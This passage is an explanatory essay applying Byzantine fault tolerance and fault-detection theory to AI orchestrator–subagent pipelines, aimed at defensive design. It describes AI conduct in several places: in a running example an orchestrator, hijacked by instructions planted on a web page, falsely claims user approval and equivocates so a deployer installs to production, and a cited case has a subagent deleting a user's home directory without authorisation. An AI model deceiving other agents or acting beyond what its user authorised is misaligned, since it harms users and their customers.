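# Byzantine fault tolerance and what an AI subagent can know about a compromised orchestrator

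## Byzantine faults and the chain from user to orchestrator to subagent

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep working correctly while some of them fail in arbitrary ways, such as sending false or contradictory messages to the rest. Researchers at SRI International worked out the basic theory in the late 1970s for a NASA-sponsored project, and engineers have since applied it to flight controls, replicated services and blockchains. It also bears on the many AI pipelines in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, its subagents. A subagent sees only what the orchestrator sends, which raises the question of what it can know about whether an order is proper.

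Pipelines of this kind already do routine work unattended. In *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source*, the software developer Dan Holloran (2026) describes one that has done most of the maintenance on Holloran's code since June. Five times a day, it reads the issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes) in nine repositories and hands each task to a subagent. Issues and pull requests are text, often written by strangers, and an attacker would also reach an orchestrator through text.

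### Crashes, Byzantine faults and the third processor

The simplest way for a computer to fail is to crash and stop sending messages. Machines that expect a message by a certain time can detect that it is missing and carry on without the crashed machine. A Byzantine fault is a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different parties. A crash is a mild Byzantine fault. A much worse one occurs when a machine keeps answering promptly and in the right format, but gives correct answers to some machines and wrong answers to others, so that the working machines cannot even agree that something is broken. Sending conflicting statements about the same matter to different receivers is called equivocation.

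The definition covers behaviour regardless of motive, so a bad voltage can cause a Byzantine fault just as a saboteur can. Applied to AI agents, the term covers an orchestrator under an attacker's control, one that has misread its instructions, and one that has made up an approval. A designer can ask whether the pipeline would survive such a fault without first working out which kind is most likely. However, protecting against arbitrary behaviour takes more machines and more messages than protecting against crashes.

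Before 1980, engineers' standard defence against a faulty processor was to run the same computation on three processors and take the majority result. Leslie Lamport recalls, in a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), that people generally assumed a three-processor system could tolerate one fault. The paper proved that it cannot if the faulty processor can send conflicting information to the other two.

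Voting masks a wrong answer only if the working processors all start from the same data, and each reading comes from a single physical source, such as a sensor or clock. If a faulty altimeter reports 100 metres to one processor and 900 to another, both can compute correctly and still disagree. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, reject the obvious hardware fix of having every processor read the same wire, because a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Even a working source can cause disagreement, because two processors that read a clock while it is advancing may get different times. Similarly, two subagents may get different instructions if one reads a task description just before the user edits it and the other just after. The processors therefore have to exchange the values they received, but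 with only three processors, a single faulty one can make that exchange fail too. In general, tolerating f faulty machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines in total, unless the messages are signed.

Lamport complains in his note that he gets too much of the credit. People working on SIFT, a NASA-sponsored project, had formulated the problem before he arrived at SRI. Robert Shostak found the solution for four processors and the general impossibility result, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport contributed the version with signatures. The result was slow to reach aerospace engineers. A former Boeing engineer wrote to Lamport in 1997 that the builders of the company's passenger planes had designed for Byzantine faults since coming across the work in 1986. Boeing's military aircraft and space station teams still did not understand the problem in the late 1980s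 and early 1990s.

### The Byzantine Generals Problem

Lamport introduced the generals two years after the proof to draw attention to the problem. He thought the dining philosophers problem, another problem in computing, had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, so he decided to give this one a story too. The generals were Albanian at first, because Albania was so closed that Lamport thought no Albanian would be around to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere, and the generals became Byzantine. By Lamport's account, the main reason for writing the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name.

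In the story, several divisions of the Byzantine army camp around an enemy city. Each division has its own general, and the generals, some of whom may be traitors, can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals want to agree on the same plan and to keep a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues note that the second goal is hard to make precise because it requires defining a bad plan, so they consider how the generals reach a decision instead. Each general i observes the enemy and sends the others a value v(i), such as "attack" or "retreat". Every general then applies the same rule, such as a majority vote, to the list v(1), …, v(n). A few traitors can swing that vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could count as bad.

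What remains is to make sure that all loyal generals hold the same list, and that a loyal general's entry in it is the value that general really sent. Both requirements concern one sender at a time, so it is enough to solve the problem for a single sender and repeat the solution for each general. In that form a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
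- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

IC stands for "interactive consistency". When the commander is loyal, IC2 implies IC1, so IC1 matters only when the commander is a traitor. IC2 does not apply in that case, so the problem requires only that the loyal lieutenants all do the same thing, whatever it is. This is reasonable for an army, since half an attack is worse than a full attack or none.

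Later work on distributed systems divides such guarantees into safety, which means that nothing wrong is ever agreed, and liveness, which means that something is eventually agreed. IC1 and IC2 are mostly about safety, but the word "obey" also implies some liveness, because the lieutenants must end up with an order even if a traitorous commander sends none. Lamport and colleagues therefore assume that a lieutenant can detect a missing message, and they make "retreat" the default order. An AI pipeline needs a default as well, and "do nothing" is the natural candidate, though it is a poor one for an agent halfway through changing a database. Safety is easy to achieve without liveness, since a subagent that refuses every order will never carry out a bad one, but such a subagent would be useless.

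### From generals to agents

The 1982 paper translates its military terms into computing terms. The commander is the unit that generates an input, the lieutenants are the processors that use it, and "loyal" means nonfaulty. Extending the translation to AI agents is an inference, but the roles correspond fairly well. Two of the terms below, client and replica, come from later work on replicated services, in which several copies of a server process the same requests so that the service survives the loss of some copies.

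| Distributed computing | AI pipeline |
|---|---|
| Commander (in later papers, leader or primary) | Orchestrator |
| Lieutenants | Subagents |
| Client, who submits a request | User |
| Replicas, which all process the same request | Copies of one agent, all given the same task |

"Coordinator" serves as the general word for any node that issues orders to others, whether a commander, a leader or an orchestrator.

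An invented case shows where the translation holds. A user asks for a library upgrade on a test server. An orchestrator directs three subagents: a coder, which adapts the program to the new version of the library; a tester, which runs the tests; and a deployer, which installs the result. While looking up what changed in the new version, the orchestrator reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions for AI agents, and it follows them. It gives the coder and the tester the same orders they would have received anyway. But it orders the deployer to install the upgrade on the production server, which real customers use, and falsely states that the user has approved this.

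The deployer never saw the user's request and cannot contact the user. Everything it knows about the job, including the statement about approval, came through the orchestrator. That makes the orchestrator an unverifiable coordinator, meaning one whose orders the receiver cannot check against any evidence that did not pass through the coordinator.

The generals analogy fits this case less well than the table suggests, partly because the subagents do different jobs. Loyal lieutenants are all supposed to get the same order, but a coder and a deployer should get different ones, so IC1 cannot apply to their orders as wholes. It can still apply to the facts behind the orders, such as which server the user named and whether the user approved production, because those should be the same for every subagent. An orchestrator that tells the coder "test server" and the deployer "production" is equivocating,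 even though their instructions would differ anyway. IC1 applies unchanged when a pipeline runs several copies of one agent on the same task.

A more serious mismatch is that the user wants a legitimate action, not just the common action the army wants. If the compromised orchestrator tells all three subagents that the user has approved production, they all act on the same false statement, so IC1 holds. IC2 is also met, because it applies only when the commander is loyal. The upgrade still goes to the wrong server. Lamport and colleagues knew of this limit in their own setting. They write that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution can guarantee only that every processor uses the same one. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system, but warn that the processors must still agree on what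 the radars reported. The equivalent for the deployer would be a second route for the user's approval.

It is also debatable who the commander is. In the story the commander is the source of the order, but an orchestrator is supposed to pass on someone else's wishes. We could instead treat the user as a loyal commander and the orchestrator as a treacherous lieutenant who carries the messages. IC2 would then require the deployer to do what the user asked and leave production alone, a protection the user lacks when the orchestrator is the commander. But this requirement is impossible to guarantee. In their treatment of armies where not everyone can reach everyone, Lamport and colleagues note that if traitors relay every message from the commander to a lieutenant, nothing can ensure that the lieutenant gets the order. The deployer is in this position because the pipeline doesn't connect it to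 the user except through the orchestrator.

Another questionable assumption in the paper is that a loyal general always executes the algorithm correctly. A language-model agent that nobody has attacked may still misread a message or skip a step, which would make it faulty under the theory. In a pipeline, f therefore has to include agents that make ordinary mistakes as well as compromised ones.

### What developers tell their models about orchestrators

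Anthropic and OpenAI have published some guidance on how far a subagent should defer to its orchestrator. Under the January text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a Claude orchestrator acts as an operator (the business or developer that deploys the model), a user, or both towards its Claude subagents. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information and carries no authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by the role that the application assigns to the message containing them. It gives tool outputs and the model's own messages no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some. OpenAI announced a revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with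 a new note that the model should not get round prohibitions by delegating.

Both schemes attach authority to a position in the conversation, and a compromised orchestrator still occupies its position. The deployer in the example would be following the published rules if it gave the order the weight due to an operator. Anthropic advises Claude to be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic. It also advises more care with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions that restrain it. By analogy, the deployer could accept an order to stay off production at face value but should want better grounds for an order to touch it. But this advice only tells the deployer how much to doubt an order, and the deployer has no second source in this pipeline to check it against. Anthropic says it will likely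 provide more detailed guidance on systems that combine several models.

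## What a single subagent can detect about its orchestrator

The deployer in the running example hears only from the orchestrator. Letting it check the orchestrator's messages with another subagent would help little. The three-processor result shows that if the two accounts conflict and messages are unsigned, the deployer can't tell whether the orchestrator or the other subagent is faulty.

### The argument with three generals

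Lamport and colleagues explain that result with an army of three, a commander and two lieutenants, any one of whom may be a traitor. Every message arrives, and the receiver knows who sent it, but the messages are oral, meaning that anyone who passes one on can alter it unnoticed. Signed messages would let anyone verify the author and the content.

The argument compares two situations from the point of view of Lieutenant 1:

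1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". IC2 applies because the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. The commander is a traitor who orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat".

In both situations, Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from the other lieutenant. Further questions don't help if the traitor lies consistently, so Lieutenant 1 must act the same way in both. IC2 requires an attack in the first situation, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack in the second. The same reasoning, with the lieutenants swapped, shows that Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. In the second situation, one loyal lieutenant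 therefore attacks while the other retreats. This violates IC1, so no procedure can satisfy both conditions.

Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper contains the rigorous version.

If Lieutenant 1 refuses to act on a disputed order, he breaks IC2 in the first situation, where the commander is loyal and the other lieutenant is lying. If a lieutenant disobeyed whenever a colleague reported a different order, any colleague could block any order. The same should hold for agents, though this is an inference. If the deployer stopped work whenever the tester reported a conflicting instruction, an attacker who controlled only the tester could block every deployment. Stopping sometimes does less harm in a pipeline than in an army, since a deployer that pauses to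 ask the user loses only time. In the running example, however, the deployer has no way to ask.

The deployer is also worse off than Lieutenant 1, who at least learns that somebody is lying. The deployer receives only one order from one source, so it sees no contradiction that would reveal a lie.

### Facts, evidence and a sum of 23

The three-general argument concerns a single order with two possible values. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009) ask more generally when some correct machines can prove, from everything they have seen, that another machine is faulty.

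In their model, each node runs an assigned algorithm that determines its next step from its current state and inputs. A node is correct if all its behaviour follows from the algorithm, and faulty otherwise. Some inputs are signed messages from other nodes, and others come through the node's terminal, which stands for any local connection that other nodes cannot observe.

An execution is a complete history of the system, with every input and output at every node. Each node sees only part of the execution, but everything it sees rules out some possible executions. For example, if node K receives a message from node D, K can discard every execution in which D never sent it. The paper defines a fact as a set of executions. A node knows a fact if the set contains every execution consistent with what the node has seen, and it combines two facts by taking their intersection.

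Faulty nodes can lie, so a correct node accepts another node's claim only with evidence. In this paper, evidence consists of signed messages. A message signed by a node D proves that D sent it, and if D includes an earlier message in it, that also proves D received the earlier message. Systems with other kinds of evidence may detect more, according to the paper.

Their example is a small addition problem. Nodes F and H must each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D must add the two numbers and send the sum to K. K receives 23. The largest possible sum is 20, so K can rule out every execution in which D, F and H are all correct. That still leaves many explanations, of which the paper draws six:

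| F sends | H sends | D reports | Faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 23 | D |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | H |
| 18 | 5 | 23 | F |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | F and H |
| 7 | 38 | 23 | D and H |
| 81 | 19 | 23 | D, F and H |

K knows that at least one of the three is faulty, but not which ones or how many. K can infer this only because the rules limit the numbers to 10. If F and H could send numbers up to 100, 23 would be a plausible sum and K would have no reason to suspect a fault.

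### Four classes of fault

Whether a fault is detectable depends on who is looking and whom they suspect. Let N be the set of all nodes, C a set of correct nodes that pool their evidence, and S a set of suspects, at least one of which is faulty. A is the algorithm and e is what actually happened. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov then need two more pieces of notation:

- φ⁺(C, e) is what the nodes in C can establish from the messages they sent or received. φ±(C, e) also includes negative facts, about messages they did not send or receive.
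- π(A, Z, X) is the set of executions that fit the facts Z and in which every node in X is correct. If this set is empty (∅), at least one node in X must be faulty.

Every fault falls into exactly one of four classes:

| Class | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | π(A, φ±(C, e), N) ≠ ∅ | Everything C has seen fits a history in which no node is faulty. |
| Ambiguous | π(A, φ±(C, e), N) = ∅ and π(A, φ±(C, e), C ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | Some node must be faulty, but the suspects could all be innocent. |
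| Omission | π(A, φ±(C, e), C ∪ S) = ∅ and π(A, φ⁺(C, e), C ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | A suspect must be faulty, but only because a required message is missing. |
| Commission | π(A, φ⁺(C, e), C ∪ S) = ∅ | The messages that C does have prove that a suspect is faulty. |

Small changes to the addition problem produce all four classes of fault. The report of 23 is a commission fault if K suspects all three nodes, but it is ambiguous if K suspects only D, because H may have sent 16 and D may have added correctly. Widening the set of suspects to all three makes the fault detectable again. If no sum ever arrives, at least one of the three has committed an omission fault. If F and H send 7 and 5 but D reports 17, the fault is non-observable, because a correct D would have reported 17 if F and H had sent 9 and 8.

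### Why two of the classes are undetectable

In the paper, a fault detector is an addition to the algorithm that makes each node repeatedly issue a list of the nodes it considers faulty. Its two main requirements are completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a suspect is faulty, then from some point on, some correct node names a suspect in every list it issues. Accuracy means that no correct node accuses another correct node forever, so whenever an innocent node is listed, it must later be removed.

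For a non-observable fault, the proof constructs a bad execution, in which the fault occurs, and a good one, in which every node is correct. In the bad execution, the nodes outside C collude by sharing their signing keys and sending C exactly the messages it would have received in the good one. C cannot see what happens at their terminals, so that can differ between the two executions. Completeness requires each node c in C to eventually accuse some suspect permanently in the bad execution, while accuracy requires c to repeatedly clear the same suspect in the good one. But c observes the same events in both executions and runs a deterministic algorithm, so it issues the same lists in both and cannot satisfy both requirements.

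The proof for ambiguous faults is nearly the same. The two executions again look identical to C, but in one a suspect is faulty, and in the other all the suspects are correct and the fault lies elsewhere. Lieutenant 1 is in this position with the commander as the only suspect, since he can tell from the conflicting reports that someone is lying but not whether it is the commander.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that the other two classes can be detected. In their method for commission faults, each node attaches a record of all its steps to the messages it forwards for checking. A checker can prove a node faulty if a recorded step breaks the algorithm or if the node has signed two conflicting records. The checking requires extra messages, but anyone can then verify the accusation from the signed records alone.

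Unless the system has a known limit on delays, nodes can't be sure that a missing message was omitted, because it may be late. They can suspect the sender, but they must withdraw the suspicion if the message arrives. A known limit lets the system set deadlines. *GeoShield* (2025), a design for control systems spread over several regions, gives every message a deadline and counts a late one as an omission fault.

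### Sorting the orchestrator's orders

Applying these classes to an AI pipeline is an inference, and it requires assuming what the pipeline's rules are, because an orchestrator can only break rules that exist. Suppose the upgrade pipeline has three rules. The user names one server for the whole job, the orchestrator must send the deployer the number of tests passed before ordering an installation, and an installation on production needs the user's approval. The deployer is the only member of C, and the orchestrator is the only suspect.

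The false claim of approval is a non-observable fault. The user's request reaches the orchestrator through what Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call a terminal, so the deployer cannot see it. If the user really had approved production, a correct orchestrator would have sent the deployer the same order in the same words, so the deployer cannot tell the two cases apart by reasoning about the order. Older papers give similar examples. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, a fault that nobody can detect without other stations or a satellite image. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same three researchers, mentions a storage node that falsely reports a full disk.

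An order can also be wrong because of what the orchestrator left out. If the user wrote "upgrade the library, but don't touch the customer database" and the orchestrator passed on only the first half, the deployer would see a normal order. Although this resembles an omission fault, it is also non-observable, because the order fits a history in which the user set no such limit. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, observes that an agent further down the chain can receive the task without the user's limits on it. It cites a case in which a subagent deleted most of a user's home directory without any attacker being involved. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full file-system access that the user's request had never authorised.

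Other faults are easier to see:

- **Ambiguous.** The orchestrator reports that 412 of 400 tests passed. Something is wrong, but the tester may have miscounted. If the deployer suspects the tester as well as the orchestrator, this becomes a commission fault, like the sum of 23.
- **Omission.** The orchestrator never sends the test results. The deployer can suspect it, and can treat the matter as settled if the pipeline sets a deadline.
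- **Commission.** The orchestrator first tells the deployer that the user named the test server, and later that the user named production. The rules allow one server per job, so no correct orchestrator would send both messages.

The orchestrator in the running example avoids that last mistake by equivocating between the coder and the deployer, so that each receives consistent orders. The deployer alone has no evidence of this, but if the coder and the deployer pooled their signed orders, they could prove a commission fault. *PeerReview* describes a comparable case, in which a server with ten units of storage to lend grants eight to one client and five to another at the same time. Each grant looks fine to the client that receives it, and the clients can detect the fault only by cooperating.

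Haeberlen and colleagues argue that undetectable faults matter little in practice, because if no correct node can observe a fault, the faulty nodes are behaving as if they were correct. *GeoShield* gives the same reason for considering only observable faults. The argument works when only the nodes can be harmed, but it fails for the deployer. An order that the deployer has no reason to object to can still cause a bad installation on production, which harms the user and the user's customers, none of whom is a node in the pipeline.

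Detection can also come too late. PeerReview exposes a fault only after it has affected a correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this is not good enough for irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of an important document. A deployer that realizes after the installation that its orders conflicted may be able to roll back the software, but it can't take back emails that the new version has already sent to customers.

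### What the deployer may believe

Logicians have studied the same limits by asking what an agent can know. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi et al., 2019) starts from the principle that an agent may act on a precondition only if it knows the precondition holds. When agents are reliable and messages may take any amount of time, an agent can learn of a distant event only through a chain of messages that starts where the event happened. When agents can be Byzantine, such a chain is not enough, because one bad agent in it could fabricate evidence for anything. Kuznets and colleagues prove that information travels reliably only if every agent in at least one chain is correct.

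Agents in a system with Byzantine faults cannot know, in the strict sense, that any event took place. *Communication Modalities* (2024) summarises the proof, which is a formal version of the philosophers' brain-in-a-vat argument. For any history that an agent has recorded, there is another possible run in which the agent records exactly the same history and none of it happened. *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) shows that perfect clocks do not remove the problem, and that an agent cannot know that another agent is correct, or even that it is correct itself. This last point matters in practice for a language model, since the deployer might have misread a legitimate order.

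Knowledge is therefore too much to ask for, and researchers use a weaker notion of belief. Agent i believes φ if it knows that φ is true provided i itself is working correctly:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ)

Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, use this notion to work out what a message is worth. Suppose that agent j, when correct, sends a certain message only if j believes φ. An agent i that receives the message from j may then believe only the conditional statement

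Bᵢ(correctⱼ → Bⱼφ)

In the running example, the orchestrator's claim justifies the deployer in believing only that *if* the orchestrator is working correctly, the user approved production. Confident or detailed wording does not justify believing anything stronger.

An agent can avoid having to assume that a particular chain of agents is correct by collecting reports that reached it along separate chains, with no agent in more than one chain. If at most f agents are faulty, f + 1 chains are enough, because at least one must consist entirely of correct agents. If the agent has already identified a set F of faulty agents, it needs only f − |F| + 1 chains that avoid them.

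In the upgrade pipeline, every chain from the user to the deployer runs through the orchestrator, so no two chains are separate. With f = 1, the deployer would need two separate chains. Adding subagents below the orchestrator doesn't help, because their information about the user also comes through the orchestrator. If the deployer caught the orchestrator in a lie, it would know not to trust its orders, but it would still need at least one chain that avoids the orchestrator to learn what the user wanted, and it has none.

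An agent can sometimes establish that another agent is faulty, but never that it is correct. Schlögl and Schmid show that a single message is enough to prove a fault if no correct agent would send it in any run. One example is a message that contradicts the sender's earlier account of its own past. A message that a correct agent could not have sent in the actual run, but could have sent in another, is not enough, because the receiver does not know which run it is in. The false claim of approval is of this second kind, since a correct orchestrator would not have made it given what the user really said, but would have made it in plenty of other runs.

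### A language model has no fixed algorithm

All of these results depend on comparing a node's behavior with an algorithm. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov write that generic faults cannot be defined without one. PeerReview detects faults by replaying a node's log on a reference copy of the node's software and comparing the outputs, which works only if the software is deterministic. An orchestrator built on a language model provides no such standard for comparison, which is the main difficulty in applying the theory to AI agents.

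*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, notes that an agent's sequence of tool calls emerges only as the model runs, from a context that includes untrusted documents and messages from other agents. An orchestrator's orders are usually free text. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studied communication faults between language-model agents, which often exchange open-ended natural language that each agent interprets in its own way. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% remained silent. The study covered communication faults in general, so the figure does not estimate how often a lying orchestrator would escape notice.

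Under Schlögl and Schmid's test, an order proves a fault only if no history would lead a correct orchestrator to send it. "Install on production now and skip the tests" is alarming, but it doesn't prove a fault, because a user with an urgent security problem might have asked for exactly that. So few single orders in free text are provably faulty, although many are suspicious. This is an inference from the theory. Even without proof, a deployer may guess correctly that an order is faulty, just as a bank clerk may spot a fraudulent request that breaks no rule.

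Randomness is the smaller part of the difficulty. Schlögl and Schmid's framework already allows a correct agent to choose among several actions. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to assign responsibility for harm done by AI agents, describes an older system, CSAR, that handled randomness by logging each node's random choices along with its inputs. Designers could similarly log the model's version, full context and random seed, and then replay the run.

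But replaying the run would not expose the compromised orchestrator. Given the same planted web page and the same seed, the same model should produce the same bad order again, and the replay would match the log. *AUDITA* states the general limitation that replay cannot detect flaws in software that was executed faithfully. If we treat the model itself as the algorithm, the hijacked orchestrator is not faulty, so the standard for correct behavior has to come from something other than the model.

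A subagent could try to judge its orchestrator by the quality of its results. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it departs from ideal behaviour and sends unreliable information, even if it follows the protocol and simply gets the answer wrong. The paper treats honest errors and deliberate manipulation as indistinguishable to the other agents. This definition works well when someone can look up the correct answer afterwards. It gives the deployer little help, because only the user knows the correct answer to "does the user want this on production?"

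### Fixed formats and preconditions

A more promising standard is a set of explicit rules about the orders. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) suggests that distributed systems in general can look only for behaviour that violates the specification of the problem, rather than for every departure from an assigned algorithm. For an orchestrator, it is then enough to specify what it must never write, without anyone having to predict its correct orders.

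How much this catches depends on how strict the rules are. Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit, and give the example of a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If zero is a valid amount, freeloaders can declare zero without breaking the protocol, so no detector can expose them. If the protocol sets a minimum, anyone who refuses to store that much breaks it and can be exposed. The limit of 10 in the addition problem likewise gives a detector a rule to check against.

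For the upgrade pipeline, the designer could replace free-text orders with a form. Each order would state a job number, an action, a server chosen from a list of two, the test results, the limits set by the user and, for production, an approval number. The deployer would reject an order with an empty field, and would treat a change of server within a job as proof of a fault. The effect on the earlier examples can be worked out, again as an inference:

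| What the orchestrator does | Free-text orders | Orders on a form |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a production install without mentioning approval | Non-observable, since approval may have gone unmentioned | Commission |
| Changes the server halfway through a job | Usually non-observable, since the user may have changed plans | Commission |
| Forgets to pass on the user's limits | Non-observable | Commission, because the field is empty |
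| States falsely that the user set no limits | Non-observable | Non-observable |
| Invents an approval | Non-observable | Non-observable |

The form catches careless orchestrators better than dishonest ones. This is still useful because careless agents also count towards f. An attacker who hijacks the orchestrator also has to produce a complete and consistent set of lies, though this is probably not very hard for a capable model.

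Several recent designs work along these lines. *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes a supply-chain framework in which every handover between agents follows a contract that specifies the fields, their types and a precondition. Automatic checks cover required fields and dependencies, while an agent judges whether the chosen method is appropriate. If the orchestrator cannot resolve a step in its plan, that step blocks. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a program that checks each call against fixed contracts before passing it on. The checks include the caller's authority, the argument types and the resources the call may touch, and the program requires approval for some calls.

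A precondition is most useful when it refers to something the orchestrator does not supply. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel agent that may book a hotel only if the system has a recorded rating of at least 7. The rating comes from a separate assessment tool, and a pending assessment does not count. The contract can reserve part of the system's state for the results. An orchestrator that only asserted "this hotel is excellent" would not get its booking. In the upgrade pipeline, the tester could similarly write its results to a record that the deployer reads directly. The deployer would still rely on the tester for that fact, but no longer on the orchestrator.

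There is some evidence that agents fail to use even the information they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 published failures of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to help with the annotation. In most of them, the record of the run already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. In a third of the runs, the fault was detected, but the response never removed the error. The paper concludes that fixing the task contract at the start and checking beliefs against the environment are among the controls that would have addressed these failures. Since all 95 runs were failures, they don't show how often such evidence goes unused in pipelines generally, and a single subagent might not have seen the evidence in the full record. Still, the findings suggest that many pipelines are well short of the theoretical limit, and that a deployer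 which mechanically checked its orders would catch faults that agents now miss or ignore.

Such checks are only as good as the contracts behind them. *Responsibility Boundaries* warns that a compromised coordinator can exploit an overly broad contract by sending valid arguments. If the deployer's contract allows any library to be installed on any server, an order to install one in production passes every check. A narrower contract would require an approval number. The orchestrator could make one up, but "approval 4471" would be a more definite claim than "the user is happy with this", and anyone with access to the approval records could look it up.

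## Evidence a subagent can gather: signatures, side channels and shared logs

A digital signature is much harder to fake than an approval number, and a fake approval number works until somebody looks it up. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. If the deployer in the running example required the user's signature before changing production, the compromised orchestrator could not just claim to have approval. The orchestrator's own signed orders are also useful, mainly as evidence against it.

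### How two signatures convict a commander

In their analysis of how signatures change the generals' problem, Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message unnoticed, and that anyone can verify the signature. They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures, so traitors may sign for one another.

Their algorithm for this setting, SM(m), tolerates m traitors. With f as the number of traitors, SM(f) works like this:

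1. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant keeps a list of the different orders that arrive with the commander's signature. When a new one arrives, the lieutenant adds it to the list, signs the message too, and sends it to every lieutenant who has not yet signed it. A message that already carries f lieutenants' signatures goes no further.
3. When no more messages can arrive, every lieutenant applies the same rule to the list. If the list contains one order, the rule must pick it, and if the list is empty, the rule must pick "retreat". For longer lists any rule will do, as long as everyone uses it.

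Suppose there are three generals, f = 1, and the commander is the traitor. He signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. Each lieutenant forwards his order to the other, so both end up with the list {attack, retreat}. They apply the same rule to this list, so they take the same action and IC1 holds. Both also know that the commander is a traitor, because his signature is on two different orders and nobody can forge a loyal commander's signature.

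If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor instead, he can still claim that the order was "retreat", but he has no signed order to prove it. Lieutenant 1's list contains only "attack", so he attacks, as IC2 requires. Signatures let Lieutenant 1 distinguish these two situations, which looked identical to him with oral messages.

Several traitors might hold back an order and reveal it to a single loyal lieutenant at the last moment. The limit of f signatures defeats this trick. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are traitors, so an order that arrives with f lieutenants' signatures has at least one loyal signer, who has already sent it to the others. SM(f) therefore works for any number of generals, whereas oral messages require at least 3f + 1.

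In a pipeline, two signed orders prove that the orchestrator is faulty only if they disagree about a fact that should be the same for every subagent, such as the server the user named. Such a disagreement is easiest to establish if the orders use a form with separate fields, like the one described earlier, because differences between two signed paragraphs of free text can usually be explained away.

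A signature also doesn't show that an order is right. The planted web page changes what the orchestrator writes, but the orchestrator still signs with its own key. The order to install on production would therefore carry a valid signature, and the deployer would learn only that the orchestrator sent it. Nor does a signature show that the signer was correctly informed. A loyal commander whose scouts have lied to him will sign a disastrous order in good faith, and so will a user whom the orchestrator has misled.

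### Links that avoid the orchestrator

SM(f) exposes the traitor only because the lieutenants can talk to each other. Lamport and colleagues also study armies in which some generals cannot exchange messages directly, using a graph with a line between each pair of generals who can. If two loyal lieutenants can reach each other only through traitors, no algorithm can guarantee that they obey the same order.

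With signed messages, SM(n − 2) solves the problem for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can all reach one another along paths that contain no traitors. If there are at most f traitors, and any two loyal generals are at most d links apart along such a path, SM(f + d − 1) is enough and saves messages. The paper's extension of the oral-message algorithm needs far more connections. With the minimum of 3f + 1 generals, every general must have a direct link to every other.

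The usual pipeline fails even the weaker requirement. It is a hub-and-spoke network, so the orchestrator talks to every subagent and the subagents never talk to each other. If the orchestrator is the traitor, the three loyal subagents have no connection to one another. The coder and the deployer each hold one of the two signed orders that together would prove a fault, but no subagent sees both.

A single link between the coder and the deployer would be enough for those two. Lamport and colleagues prove that loyal generals connected by a short enough path of loyal generals obey the same order, even if the rest of the network is disconnected. A chain from coder to tester to deployer would connect all three, with d = 2, so handling one traitor would require SM(2). But if an attacker also controlled the tester, the coder and the deployer would lose contact, so a direct link between them is worth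 having too.

If the user signs a message, the orchestrator can still withhold it but can't change it. The deployer gets either the real order or no order, and if it does nothing by default, it stays off production. In the terms of the first section, the signature provides safety but not liveness.

### SUNDR and the hidden patch

The classical system that most resembles a hub-and-spoke pipeline is a file server. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, describe a way for clients to share files through a single server that none of them trusts. Li (2006), in *Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure*, gives a real example of the threat. In November 2003, an intruder took over the servers that held the source code of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and the administrators had to freeze development for several days while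 they checked the damage by hand.

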